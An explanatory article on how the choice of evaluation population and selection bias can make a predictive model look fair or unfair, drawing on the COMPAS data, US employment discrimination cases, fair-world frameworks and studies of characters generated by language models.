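# Choosing the population for a fairness evaluation: how selection bias can make a model look fair or unfair

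## What a fairness metric measures, and on whom

A fairness evaluation compares a predictive model's results for different groups of people, most often defined by race, sex or age. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, employers to sort job applications, and courts to judge which defendants are likely to reoffend. The evaluator takes a set of cases, computes a rate for each group, such as the share of people approved or the share of predictions that were wrong, and measures the gap between the groups. These rates and gaps are called fairness metrics.

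Each rate is an average over the people in the set, so it depends on who those people are as well as on the model. This matters because the set is often a poor sample of everyone concerned. A bank learns whether someone repays only after lending to them, and an employer has files only on people who applied. If past discrimination influenced who got a loan or who chose to apply, a model can pass the test while being unfair to the wider population, or fail it while being fair to them.

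In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. It found that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend had received high-risk scores at nearly twice the rate of white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk score was correct about equally often for both groups. Both calculations were right, but they used different metrics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, this dispute started the field of algorithmic fairness and led many people to assume, over the objections of some scholars, that formulas are important to judging whether an algorithm is fair.

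### The metrics

X stands for the features recorded about a person, A for the person's group, and Y for the outcome of interest. Y = 1 is the outcome that merits a favourable decision, such as repaying a loan. Ŷ is the model's prediction, and Ŷ = 1 means a favourable decision. Many models first produce a score R, which a cut-off turns into Ŷ. S = 1 if the evaluator uses the person's record to compute the metric, and S = 0 if not. An expression such as P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of people in group a with Ŷ = 1.

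- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group. Equal shares of each group get the favourable decision, whatever their outcomes.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the same for every group. This is the true positive rate, the share of people who would repay who get the loan.
- Equalized odds: the true positive rate is the same for every group, and so is the false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a).
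- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) is the same for every group. Of the people approved, equal shares repay.
- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) is the same for every group at every score r. (A stricter version also requires that share to equal r.)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was a poor test of fairness. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving the same share of applicants in each group, even if it chose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Where repayment rates differ between groups, even a model that predicts every outcome correctly violates demographic parity.

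Chouldechova (2017) pointed out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given cut-off, though the two criteria look alike. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of 0.6 or 0.9, and the scores are accurate probabilities of repayment for both men and women. If the approved men split evenly between the two scores, 75% of them will repay. If four in five of the approved women have the lower score, 66% of them will. The rates differ because a larger share of the approved women have the lower score.

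The true positive rate depends on the mix in the same way. Give each creditworthy person in a group a 1 if the model approves them and a 0 if it doesn't; the true positive rate is the average of the ones and zeros. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, define the performance metrics they study like this, as quantities that one works out case by case and then averages over a distribution. (Calibration takes a whole curve of averages, one for each score.) Sorting people by their features gives

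True positive rate in group a = Σₓ P(X = x | Y = 1, A = a) × P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, A = a)

A group's true positive rate depends both on the model and on the make-up of the group's creditworthy members, which the model does not affect. For example, a model might approve 90% of creditworthy people with a long credit history and 40% of those with a short one. If a group's creditworthy members are split evenly between the two, its true positive rate is 65%. In a dataset where four-fifths of them have long histories, the same model gives a rate of 80%.

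How common the outcome is matters too. Chouldechova calls this the prevalence, p, and shows that for any classifier

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the quantity that predictive parity equalizes. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. (Y = 1 here means reoffending, so a positive prediction is bad news for the person.) If PPV were 60% and FNR 40% in both groups, the formula would give false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. That is how ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right. But the 51% and the 39% are themselves facts about the people whom the county scored in 2013 and 2014. Another set of defendants could have had other prevalences, and another gap.

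Hardt and colleagues state that their criteria depend only on the joint distribution of Y, A and Ŷ, so the same model can meet a criterion on one distribution and fail it on another. The fairness measure in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) likewise "depends jointly on the model and the data distribution". Pfohl and colleagues go further, arguing that fairness is "not an inherent property of a model" and depends on what happens to people when an institution acts on the model's output.

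Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, include the population in the definition of equal opportunity. A decision rule satisfies equal opportunity with respect to a group variable A and an event E, which specifies the people being considered. If E is S = 1, then P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a, S = 1) must be equal across groups, a requirement that concerns only the people in the data. Without the condition S = 1, the requirement concerns everyone. A model can satisfy either requirement and fail the other.

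### Three populations

The evaluation population is the people whose records go into computing the metric, those with S = 1. The deployment population is the people on whom an institution uses or will use the model. The reference population is the people for whom the evaluator wants the fairness claim to hold. The evaluator has to choose this population and justify the choice.

For a bank, the evaluation population may be the borrowers it approved in past years, since only they have a repayment record, a situation researchers call selective labels. The deployment population is everyone who applies next year. The reference population could be those same applicants, or it could also include creditworthy people in the area who never applied. The term "reference population" comes from *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), which treats the deployment population as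 the bare minimum and says there may be arguments for a wider one. Selection bias is a systematic difference between the evaluation population and the reference population caused by how people or records got into the data.

The word "target" has different meanings in different papers. In Hardt and colleagues it is the outcome Y. In Pfohl and colleagues, and in Kallus and Zhou, the target population is the people on whom someone will use the model. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) use "target population" for the population from which developers draw their sample, and "use population" for the people on whom the model is used after release. In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) refer to the target population of an audit, which is typically the people subject to the model's predictions.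 In work on moving models between datasets, the "target domain" is often just the setting in which the evaluator tests the model. Notation also varies. S stands for inclusion in Pfohl and colleagues and for the risk score in Chouldechova, while Kallus and Zhou use Z for inclusion. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained, with some justification, of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation".

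### The firm that women avoid

Fawkes and colleagues give the crude example of a firm that women know not to apply to. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women live near the firm. 500 of the men apply, but only 100 of the women do, because the firm's record puts the others off.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people nearby | 1,000 | 1,000 |
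| Applicants | 500 | 100 |
| Hires | 50 | 10 |
| Hires as a share of applicants | 10% | 10% |
| Hires as a share of qualified people | 5% | 1% |

Every applicant in the example is qualified, so the 10% hiring rate among applicants, which is the same for men and women, satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity. But equal rates don't show that the firm held men and women to the same standard. Women who apply despite the firm's reputation may well be unusually strong candidates, in which case hiring them at the same rate as men would mean holding them to a higher standard. The comparison also leaves out the 900 women who didn't apply.

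Among the qualified, a woman is one-fifth as likely as a man to end up working at the firm. That is a real difference in who gets the jobs, but the figure does not locate its cause. The rate is a product of two others:

P(hired | qualified, A) = P(applied | qualified, A) × P(hired | applied, qualified, A)

For men this is 50% × 10% = 5%, and for women 10% × 10% = 1%. The fivefold gap comes entirely from the difference in application rates. In this example, the firm's record is the assumed reason for that difference, but the counts would be the same if the women preferred a competitor or had never seen the advertisement. An evaluator would need other evidence to tell these explanations apart.

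If the firm screens with a model, that model never scored the 900 women. The 1% counts them all as not hired, which is right for judging the whole hiring process but wrong for judging the model alone. Judging the model requires knowing how many of them it would have recommended, and the firm's records don't show this. Suppose it would have recommended 10% of them and 10% of the absent men. Its true positive rates would then be equal in the wider population, and the disparity would come from recruitment. If it would have recommended only 2% of the 900 women, its true positive rate would be 2.8% for women and 10% for men.

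Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance*, found a similar split in a simulated job market of 50 employers. Some employers matched their hires to the make-up of their own applicants, a policy the paper calls local parity. If the disadvantaged group supplies 15% of such an employer's applicants, it receives 15% of the jobs, even if it makes up 25% of the population. Auditing the same employers with local statistics and with population-wide ("global") ones could give "dramatically different pictures". The simulation is deliberately simple, and Dai and colleagues do not present it as a realistic model of any labour market.

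### Selection bias, wrong labels and chance

A fairness result can also mislead when the data includes the right people but their recorded outcomes are wrong. Fawkes and colleagues describe a company that trains a hiring model on its employees' performance reviews and then checks the model's fairness against the same reviews. If managers mark some groups down unfairly, a model that predicts the reviews well can pass the check and carry the managers' prejudice into hiring. This problem, which better sampling of employees does not fix, is called label bias, or proxy label bias, because the review is a proxy for the quality the company cares about.

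Chance also affects an audit's result because, as Singh and colleagues stress, the audit yields an estimate from a limited sample. If the firm's applicants were a random draw from a larger pool of similar applicants, the standard error on the women's 10% would be √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points, and a 95% interval for the gap between men and women would run from about −6 to +6 points. The rates in the larger pool could therefore differ by several points even though both are 10% in the sample. Metrics that use only some of the records require larger samples. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues found that an audit of true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as an audit of demographic parity.

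Small samples also inflate the measured gap when the evaluator reports only its size. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, consider a model with a rate of exactly 50% in both groups. With 500 observations from one group and 2,000 from the other, the measured gap will average 1.99 percentage points, since chance differences in either direction count as positive. More data of the same kind reduces this error but not selection bias. Ten times as many application files from the firm that women avoid would give a more precise estimate of the 10%, but the files would still exclude the women who didn't apply.

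### Among the sources of harm

The habit of blaming "biased data" for all of this at once was what Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, set out to break. They listed six sources of harm:

- historical bias, where accurate data reflect an unjust world;
- representation bias, where the development data hold too little of some part of the population;
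- measurement bias, where features or labels are poor stand-ins for the real thing;
- aggregation bias, where one model serves groups that need different ones;
- evaluation bias, where the test data do not match the population or the metric does not suit the use;
- deployment bias, where people use a system in ways its makers did not intend.

The 2021 version of the paper has a seventh, learning bias, for modelling choices that widen the gaps between groups.

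Selection bias in a fairness evaluation is mostly a form of evaluation bias, with some overlap with representation bias. A common example comes from face analysis, where dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in one common benchmark and 4.4% in another, so a system could perform poorly on them and still get a good overall score.

The 2019 paper also uses two hypothetical engineers to illustrate why the sorting matters. One finds that a smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, and collecting more pictures of women reduces the problem. The other has a model that rates female job candidates low, and collecting more records of women doesn't help because the problem comes from the human ratings in the records.

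Suresh and Guttag separate representation bias from selection bias in the statistical sense, which is any difference between the sample's distribution and the true one. A group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of a perfectly drawn sample, but a model may still learn too little about it. An evaluator computes the rates behind a fairness metric within each group, so a dataset with few women gives a noisy rate for women, though not necessarily a skewed one. The rate is skewed when the women in the data differ from the women outside it in ways related to their outcomes or the model's predictions.

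## Choosing the population the fairness claim is about

The firm that women avoid passes a fairness test on its applicants but fails one on the qualified people living nearby, and it can't tell from its records which test to use. Fawkes and colleagues doubt that any general rule could identify the right population, because it depends on what the model is for and where an institution will use it. They ask evaluators to state which population they chose, how it may differ from the people in the data, and why it suits the task better than the alternatives.

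The main populations to choose from are the people an institution has already selected, the people who applied, everyone it will use the system on, everyone qualified, and all residents. Some researchers would instead judge a model against a hypothetical fair world. A wider population usually includes more of the people whom past discrimination excluded, but the evaluator knows less about them.

### From the people selected to the people affected

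People already selected have the fullest records, and they are the right population when the model will be used only on them. For example, a bank may use a model to choose which existing borrowers to offer a larger loan, and it knows how those borrowers repaid. People already selected are the wrong population when the model will also be used to decide about others, as when a lender assesses all applicants but knows only how the approved ones repaid (the selective-labels problem).

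Using all past applicants fixes some of this. The argument for using them is that an employer can only accept or reject people who apply, so it should answer for how it treats those people. The evaluator needs records of everyone the employer hired or rejected, including each person's group. To calculate error rates, the evaluator also needs a way to tell which rejected applicants deserved the job. The weakness is that the pool includes only people who thought it was worth applying.

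The argument for evaluating fairness on the deployment population, which Fawkes and colleagues consider the bare minimum, is that these people's loans or jobs depend on the model. They need not be applicants. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) describe how the Dutch tax administration used a model to choose which childcare benefit recipients to audit, and falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The model treated people of non-Dutch nationality as higher risks, and the register behind it relied heavily on tips from the public. If the public was quicker to report foreigners, as Favier and colleagues think plausible, the register held too many fraudulent foreigners and too few fraudulent Dutch citizens. A fairness test on that register would have revealed little about benefit recipients in general, any of whom the system could pick.

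The deployment population also includes future cases, so an evaluator has to test on recent cases and assume that the next ones will resemble them. The model itself can make that assumption false by changing who applies. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* analyses candidates who decide whether to apply based on the classifier's precision, which is the share of approved people who turn out to merit approval. A developer who understands this can adjust the model's precision for different kinds of candidate to influence who applies, and so raise its accuracy on the eventual applicants. A test on last year's applicants would cover people who chose to apply when the old rule was in place.

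This is also why Fawkes and colleagues think a population wider than the deployment population is sometimes justified. They ask whether a hiring model should be evaluated on the applicants to one company or on applicants to similar jobs everywhere. They cite the simulated job market of Dai and colleagues, in which people apply to the firms where they expect to succeed, so a firm's past discrimination can skew the pool of applicants on which it would be judged.

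The argument works only if the firm's conduct explains who stays away. American employment law needed a rule for which side must produce evidence of that or bear the consequences of not having it.

### Deterred applicants and the general population

In the 1970s Dianne Rawlinson, a 22-year-old graduate, applied to be a prison guard in Alabama. The state rejected her because she weighed less than 120 pounds, the minimum under a statute that also required guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall. She sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination in employment. The case against the minimums relied on national statistics for people aged 18 to 79. Together the two minimums ruled out 41.13% of women and, by the trial court's count, less than 1% of men. (The count for men must be too low, since the weight rule alone excluded 2.35% of them, but the difference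 was too small to matter.)

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Alabama objected that Rawlinson had no figures on people who had applied. The majority answered that she did not need them, because "otherwise qualified people might be discouraged from applying" by height and weight standards they knew they could not meet. The majority also saw no reason to think that people in Alabama differed much in size from other Americans.

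Figures on applicants could have hidden the effect completely. Among 1,000 women who want the job and are typical of the national population, about 411 fall below at least one of the minimums. If those women all know the rule and don't apply, but the other 589 apply, all the applicants pass and the rule appears to exclude no women.

Justice White dissented. He did not believe that women made up the same share of would-be prison guards as of the population, and he was not convinced that many of the women who seriously wanted the job would fail the height and weight minimums. He wrote that a plaintiff could show that the rule had distorted the applicant pool, but that Rawlinson had not tried. The 41% is a share of women, so his first point, about how many women want the job, does not affect it. But if the women who want the job are taller and heavier than average, the national figure overstates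 the effect of the rule, and nobody had measured them.

The majority dealt with this gap in the evidence by leaving it to the employer to fill. Once a plaintiff's figures show a gross disparity, the employer may bring better ones, and Alabama brought none. Justice Rehnquist, who agreed with the result, stressed how weak the state's defence had been and warned against reading the decision as the end of all height and weight rules. Rawlinson had established only a prima facie case, the first stage, after which an employer can still defend a requirement as related to the job. Alabama said that guards needed strength but offered no evidence connecting strength to its minimums. (The Court did let the state reserve some posts in its men's maximum-security prisons for men.)

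Residents at large make a good reference population when most people could do the job and the traits under test are well documented. Public statistics often describe residents, which makes them the easiest broad population to use when evaluating a simple rule. Alabama's rule, for example, needed two measurements per person, both available from national surveys. Residents are among the hardest populations to use for a predictive model. A credit model may need dozens of features that no survey records, and calculating its true positive rate also requires knowing who would have repaid.

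### Qualified people, and where to look for them

On the same day, 27 June 1977, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, a case about teaching, a job most residents are not qualified to do. The district, in the suburbs of St. Louis, Missouri, hired its first Black teacher in 1969, and the federal government sued it in 1973. The trial court had found the small number of Black teachers unremarkable because only about 2% of the pupils were Black. The Supreme Court majority rejected that comparison and said the right one was with qualified public school teachers in the relevant labour market. It explained that general population figures had been useful in an earlier case about truck drivers because many people can drive a truck or readily learn to.

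The remaining question was which labour market was relevant. The government wanted to use St. Louis County and the city of St. Louis together, where 15.4% of teachers were Black, while the district wanted to use the county alone, where 5.7% were. The city tried to keep its teaching staff half Black, which the district said drew Black teachers away from the suburbs. In the two school years after Title VII began to apply to public employers, Hazelwood hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 were Black.

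| Labour market | Black share of teachers | Expected Black hires among 405 | Actual | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County and city | 15.4% | 62 | 15 | 6.5 |
| County alone | 5.7% | 23 | 15 | 1.7 |

The last column is the shortfall divided by the standard deviation, √(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of hires and p the Black share of the market. The Court's rule of thumb was that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance an implausible explanation. The majority wrote that what hiring figures prove "obviously depends upon the figures to which they are compared." The same 15 hires looked like strong evidence of discrimination when compared with one market but were inconclusive when compared with the other.

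The majority thought the best figure might well lie between the two. The same formula gives a shortfall of two standard deviations when the market figure is about 6.1%, and three when it is about 7.7%, so almost any compromise on geography would have counted against the district.

The Court sent the case back to the trial court to find out whether the city's hiring policy was already in force when the census counted the teachers in 1970, how far it had changed the city's staff, and how many teachers it had diverted from Hazelwood. The trial court also had to find out whether Black teachers in the city would rather work in a district like Hazelwood, and what had happened in the other county districts. These are factual questions about who could realistically have taken the jobs, and an evaluator disputing the boundary of a reference population could ask similar ones. Justice Stevens, dissenting,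 thought the record already contained the answers. He considered the city part of the market because a third of Hazelwood's new teachers lived there when Hazelwood hired them.

The case also shows the problem with judging a current decision rule by people who were already selected. Only 1.8% of all Hazelwood's teachers were Black in 1973–74, a shortfall of more than five standard deviations even against the county figure. But the district had hired many of them before Title VII applied to it, so the majority wanted the analysis to take account of hires made since. A company's existing employees likewise reflect its past hiring rules as well as its current one, so they are a poor test of the current rule.

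Justice White joined the Court's opinion but would have preferred to start with applicants. He pointed to evidence that Hazelwood had recently hired a higher percentage of its Black applicants than of its white ones. That evidence deserves some weight, and the majority agreed that reliable figures on applicants would be very relevant. But in the 1960s the district sent recruiters to predominantly white colleges and made no serious effort to recruit at the two predominantly Black four-year colleges in Missouri. A comparison among applicants would miss any effect this had on who applied. The comparison may also have been impossible, because the two sides disagreed about whether the record showed how many applicants were Black.

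For hiring, the best population is often qualified people, because it includes those whom the employer discouraged from applying and excludes those who could not do the work. But the definition of "qualified" can't use the rule under test. If Alabama had defined a qualified guard as one who met its height and weight minimums, every qualified woman would have passed. The definition can also reflect earlier discrimination, since a teaching certificate depends on who got into college. Outside statistics usually count qualified people by group, which is enough to check the make-up of an employer's hires but not to work out how a model would have scored everyone else.

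### A fair world

The populations discussed so far consist of real people, whose records and qualifications may already reflect discrimination. Favier and colleagues instead assume a fair world, a hypothetical distribution of features, groups and outcomes in which a chosen fairness criterion holds, and treat the observed data as a distorted record of it. They consider a model good if it would predict accurately in the fair world. This standard is appealing because it removes the usual conflict between fairness and accuracy. Accuracy on biased data is of doubtful value, and a model that predicts accurately in the fair world also satisfies the criterion that holds there.

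They offer two worldviews. Under statistical parity, the outcome Y is independent of the group A, so equal shares of every group merit the favourable decision. This resembles demographic parity but concerns people's outcomes, not a model's predictions. Under "We're All Equal", Y is independent of A given the features X. Two people with the same features are equally likely to merit the decision whatever their group, but the groups may differ in their features. An evaluator can also take an intermediate position and require independence only among people who share a chosen subset of the features.

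The two worldviews can disagree about the same data. Suppose 30% of male candidates and 15% of female candidates have an engineering degree. Among both men and women, 80% of those with the degree and 20% of those without it do well in the job. Overall, 38% of the men and 29% of the women do well. "We're All Equal" holds exactly, so there is nothing to correct. Under statistical parity, the nine-point gap must come from some distortion in the data. The disagreement is about whether a difference in degrees is an acceptable reason for a difference in outcomes, and more data on candidates won't resolve it.

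Nobody can sample the fair world to check, as Favier and colleagues acknowledge, and many different distortions could have produced the same records. Suppose a bank's records show that 80% of men and 60% of women repaid, and an evaluator believes in statistical parity. Perhaps 80% of all women would repay too, but repaying women were only three-eighths as likely as defaulting women to get into the records. Or perhaps only 60% of everyone would repay, but repaying men were 2⅔ times as likely as defaulting men to get in. Both explanations reproduce the bank's figures exactly, as do any number of others. Some pattern of selection will reconcile statistical parity with any dataset, so no dataset can be evidence against parity. "We're All Equal" is easier to contradict. Under the simple kind of selection that Favier and colleagues model, it implies that the ratio between the two groups' odds of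 a good outcome is the same at every value of the features.

The framework allows data to be distorted in two ways, through altered outcomes or missing records, and to simplify the mathematics it assumes that both depend only on a person's group and true outcome. Neither distortion describes what happens if past discrimination has left some borrowers with less money, so that they really are less able to repay. In that case, the records accurately reflect an unfair world, and a bank that lent to these borrowers as if they lived in the fair world could leave them with debts they can't pay.

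Still, a fair world is sometimes close to something we can observe. Favier and colleagues discuss an American healthcare algorithm that measured patients' need by the cost of their care, although the health system had spent less on Black patients with the same needs. In the fair world, the label would be the patient's actual health, which doctors can examine. Appealing to a fair world in this case amounts to asking for better measurement, which is hard to object to. When the fair world instead rests on an assumption that groups would have equal outcomes, researchers should state results about it as conditional on that assumption and also report a result for real people. Readers who reject the assumption can then see which part of the finding to discard.

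### Generated people

Image generators, and language models that write fictional characters, have no natural reference population. When a user asks for a chief executive, the system invents one, so there is no pool of applicants and no true outcome to check the output against.

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. An evaluator could compare these results with women's share of actual American chief executives (33.0%), their share of US residents (49.8%), or an equal split between men and women (50.0%), or could deny that any percentage is the right target. Women are overrepresented against all three targets, but for the model with the lowest share, the excess is 44 percentage points against the first and about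 27 against the other two. The study covered text, but the same choice arises with generated pictures.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a statistic, such as the figure for actual chief executives, does not become a standard just by being accurate. Before using one, an evaluator has to decide what the outputs represent and for what purpose, whose representation counts, how to divide the shares among those people, and which source supplies the numbers. In their own case, the purpose is to portray contemporary public life. They argue that the residents of the country named in the prompt should count, since it matters whether members of that public can appear in the role. They don't think current chief executives should set the target, because the make-up of that group results from schooling, promotion and discrimination, and copying it requires a reason, such as simulating a real workforce or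 reconstructing a historical scene.

If every resident counts equally, the target for women is 49.8% for chief executives and nurses alike. That would be an odd standard for hiring, where the Hazelwood majority insisted on counting only qualified people. But no one gains or loses a job when a model invents a character, so Zheng and colleagues would ignore qualifications unless someone defends a reason to consider them.

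Counting people equally and counting categories equally give nearly the same results for men and women, but can give very different results for religion. If five religious categories were counted equally, a faith held by 1% of residents would get 20% of the characters. Splitting one category into two would also raise its members' total share, even though the population had not changed.

In a study by Zheng and colleagues, the choice of target made little difference to which model came out best overall but a large difference to individual findings. They collected 51,840 outputs from six models, covering 12 countries or regions and six roles, and measured distance from the target on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). When prompts required the models to specify characters' race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, the average distance from targets based on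 residents ranged from 0.508 to 0.606 across the models. Using equal shares for each category as the target instead lowered these averages by only 0.04 to 0.07, and just two models swapped places in the ranking. But for a particular trait, place and role, the distance rose or fell by about 0.3 on average.

Their premise that residents are the people who count is open to challenge, as they acknowledge. They don't treat distance from the target as proof of unfairness, which would take a further argument. They ask evaluators to justify their choice of target before scoring anything against it.

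### What to write down first

An evaluator who had already seen both rows of the Hazelwood table could have chosen whichever labour market gave the verdict they preferred. Writing down the answers to these questions before computing anything makes that harder.

- Which decision is the claim about? A model that screens applications may need a different reference population from a hiring process that includes recruitment.
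- Who belongs to the population? The answer should fix the place, the dates and any qualifications closely enough that two people using it would count the same individuals.
- Why these people, and not a narrower or wider group? A population that omits some of the people on whom the institution will use the model falls below the minimum that Fawkes and colleagues set.
- Could the institution's own conduct, or the model, have changed who is in the population? Recruitment, reputation and published requirements can all do so.
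- Does the definition of "qualified" or "eligible" depend on the rule under test?
- Whose records will represent the population, and which of its members have no record, no known outcome or no recorded group?
- If people could reasonably dispute the boundary, what are the narrowest and widest versions worth defending? The evaluator should commit to reporting the result for both.
- Does the claim depend on a hypothetical fair world or a chosen demographic target? If so, what is the moral assumption behind it, who might reject it, and could any evidence count against it?

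## How evaluation samples arise in practice, and who is missing

After choosing a reference population, an evaluator has to find out why some of its members have records in the dataset and others don't. Most people in a dataset have passed through a series of filters. They came into contact with an institution and applied, someone decided in their favour, someone recorded the outcome, they consented to the use of their data, and data cleaning didn't remove their record. The evaluator lists these filters in order and identifies who drops out at each one.

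It helps to ask four questions at every filter. How many people from each group arrived, and how many got through? Who or what decided who got through? Are the people who dropped out likely to differ from those who remained in their outcomes, or in how the model would treat them? Does anyone have data on the people who dropped out?

The share of a group that reaches the dataset is a product:

P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(passes filter 1 | A = a) × P(passes filter 2 | passed filter 1, A = a) × …

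Suppose half of a group's creditworthy people apply for a loan, the bank approves 60% of those applicants, and 90% of the approved loans have ended. The dataset then includes 27% of the group's creditworthy people. A low share does not by itself skew a metric, but filters related to repayment, ability or health can skew one even when they remove few people.

| Filter | Who drops out in lending | In hiring | In policing | In medicine |
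|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | People who don't use banks | People who never see the advertisement | People whom the police never stop or arrest | People who can't reach or afford a doctor |
| Application | People who expect a refusal | People put off by the firm's reputation | No one, since nobody applies | People who feel ill but don't seek treatment |
| Past decision | Applicants the bank refused | Applicants the firm rejected | People the police released without charge | Patients whom doctors didn't test or admit |
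| Recorded outcome | Borrowers whose loans are still running | Recruits who left before their first review | Defendants in prison, who have had little chance to reoffend | Patients who moved to another hospital |
| Consent | Customers who opted out of data sharing | Applicants who didn't state their race or sex | Few people, since arrest records don't need consent | Patients who refused researchers access to their files |
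| Cleaning | Borrowers with incomplete files | Members of groups the analyst thought too small | Defendants whose score the analyst can't match to an arrest | Patients with missing test results |

An institution's own files usually begin at the second filter or later, so counts for the first filter have to come from outside sources, as they did in the Alabama and Hazelwood cases.

In policing, officers decide who enters the data. New York's stop-and-frisk records, which Kallus and Zhou analysed, cover only people whom an officer chose to stop. Officers also influence the recorded outcome, because the usual measure of reoffending is a new arrest. Someone who reoffends but isn't arrested stays in the data, wrongly recorded as not having reoffended, which is label bias. The same problem arises in medicine when a patient needs further treatment but goes to a different hospital, so the first hospital's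 records show a recovery.

Consent also filters who ends up in an audit's sample. Singh and colleagues warn that people who refuse to take part, or who answer selectively, can bias an audit's estimate. They advise auditors who can't draw a random sample of the intended population to state the result for the population they did sample.

Evaluations of language models also have filters, but these act on requests and answers instead of people. In Zheng and colleagues' 2026 study of invented characters, the researchers wrote the prompts, so none of its 51,840 outputs answers a real user's request. The prompts covered only 12 places and six roles. The models' answers were a second filter, because a character whose religion isn't stated can't count towards any religion's share, although some prompts required the models to state such traits. Each combination of model, place and role has 120 outputs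 on average, but real users surely ask for some combinations far more often than others. The sample supports claims about how six models answer these prompts. Claims about the characters that users receive would need a sample of real requests, and that sample would leave out users who don't share their conversations.

### From 11,757 defendants to 6,150

The COMPAS data are a good example because the counts are public. ProPublica obtained the scores that defendants in Broward County, Florida, received in 2013 and 2014, and collected records of their later arrests through March 2016. It then built a smaller file to study who reoffended within two years, and that file became a standard test case for fairness research. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) sorted the people in that file by COMPAS assessment date and found a mistake.

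| Stage | People left | Who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants scored before trial | 11,757 | People the police didn't arrest, or whom the county didn't score |
| ProPublica's first trimming | 10,331 | 1,426 people |
| Two-year file | 7,214 | 3,115 people with no recorded reoffence and 2 with no score category |
| Black and white defendants only | 6,150 | 1,064 people of other recorded races |

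A defendant had to be assessed by 1 April 2014 to have two years of follow-up by April 2016. ProPublica applied that cut-off to people who had not reoffended. But it kept everyone who had reoffended within two years, including 998 people assessed after the cut-off, so everyone in the file with a later assessment date is a reoffender. Barenstein removed the 998 and recalculated the results.

| | ProPublica's file | Without the 998 |
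|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years, everyone | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Reoffended, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Reoffended, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| High score was correct, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| High score was correct, white defendants | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |

The reoffending rates of 51% and 39% usually quoted for COMPAS are therefore too high. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because a false positive rate uses only people who did not reoffend, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 reoffenders it removes had received high scores about as often as the others (62% against 63%). Northpointe had used ProPublica's file without noticing the error, and the figures behind its defence change more. A high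 score is correct less often for both groups, and the difference between the groups grows from about four percentage points to six.

The last row of the first table follows a common practice among researchers. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) reviewed 69 publications that used the COMPAS data, 59 of which gave enough detail to show how they had handled race. Of those, 38 discarded some groups, 20 merged groups, and one used the data unchanged. Only that one kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups. In total, 53 of the 59 ended up with only two groups.

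Evaluators may drop very small groups because rates for them are noisy and many fairness methods assume two groups. But an evaluator who drops a group can't notice harm to it. Simson and colleagues recommend keeping small groups and reporting the uncertainty in the results for those groups.

### A review of the benchmarks

COMPAS is typical of the datasets on which researchers test fairness methods. Fawkes and colleagues reviewed a published collection of these benchmarks. For each one, they named the real decision it most resembles and asked whether the people in the data differ from the people that decision would affect. They report reviewing 14 datasets and finding selection bias in 85%, but their itemised list has 15 datasets. They exclude three that have no real decision attached and mark 11 of the remaining 12 as having selection bias, which is 92%. (11 out of 13 would give 85%.) By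 either count, the large majority of the benchmarks have selection bias.

Datasets leave people out for different reasons and at different stages of selection. Two credit datasets record defaults only for people who were already the lender's customers. A Portuguese bank's marketing data cover only customers who answered the phone. A dataset on crime in American communities omits many Midwestern communities because of a controversy over how they reported rape. Four education datasets cover only students an institution had accepted, but an admissions model would have to judge everyone who applied.

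Fawkes and colleagues cleared only one dataset, which covers diabetes patients and whether they return to hospital within 30 days. They treat it as a sample of the hospital patients whom a readmission model would assess. That is reasonable for discharge decisions, but for a claim about everyone with diabetes, the sample would be missing people who never reached a hospital.

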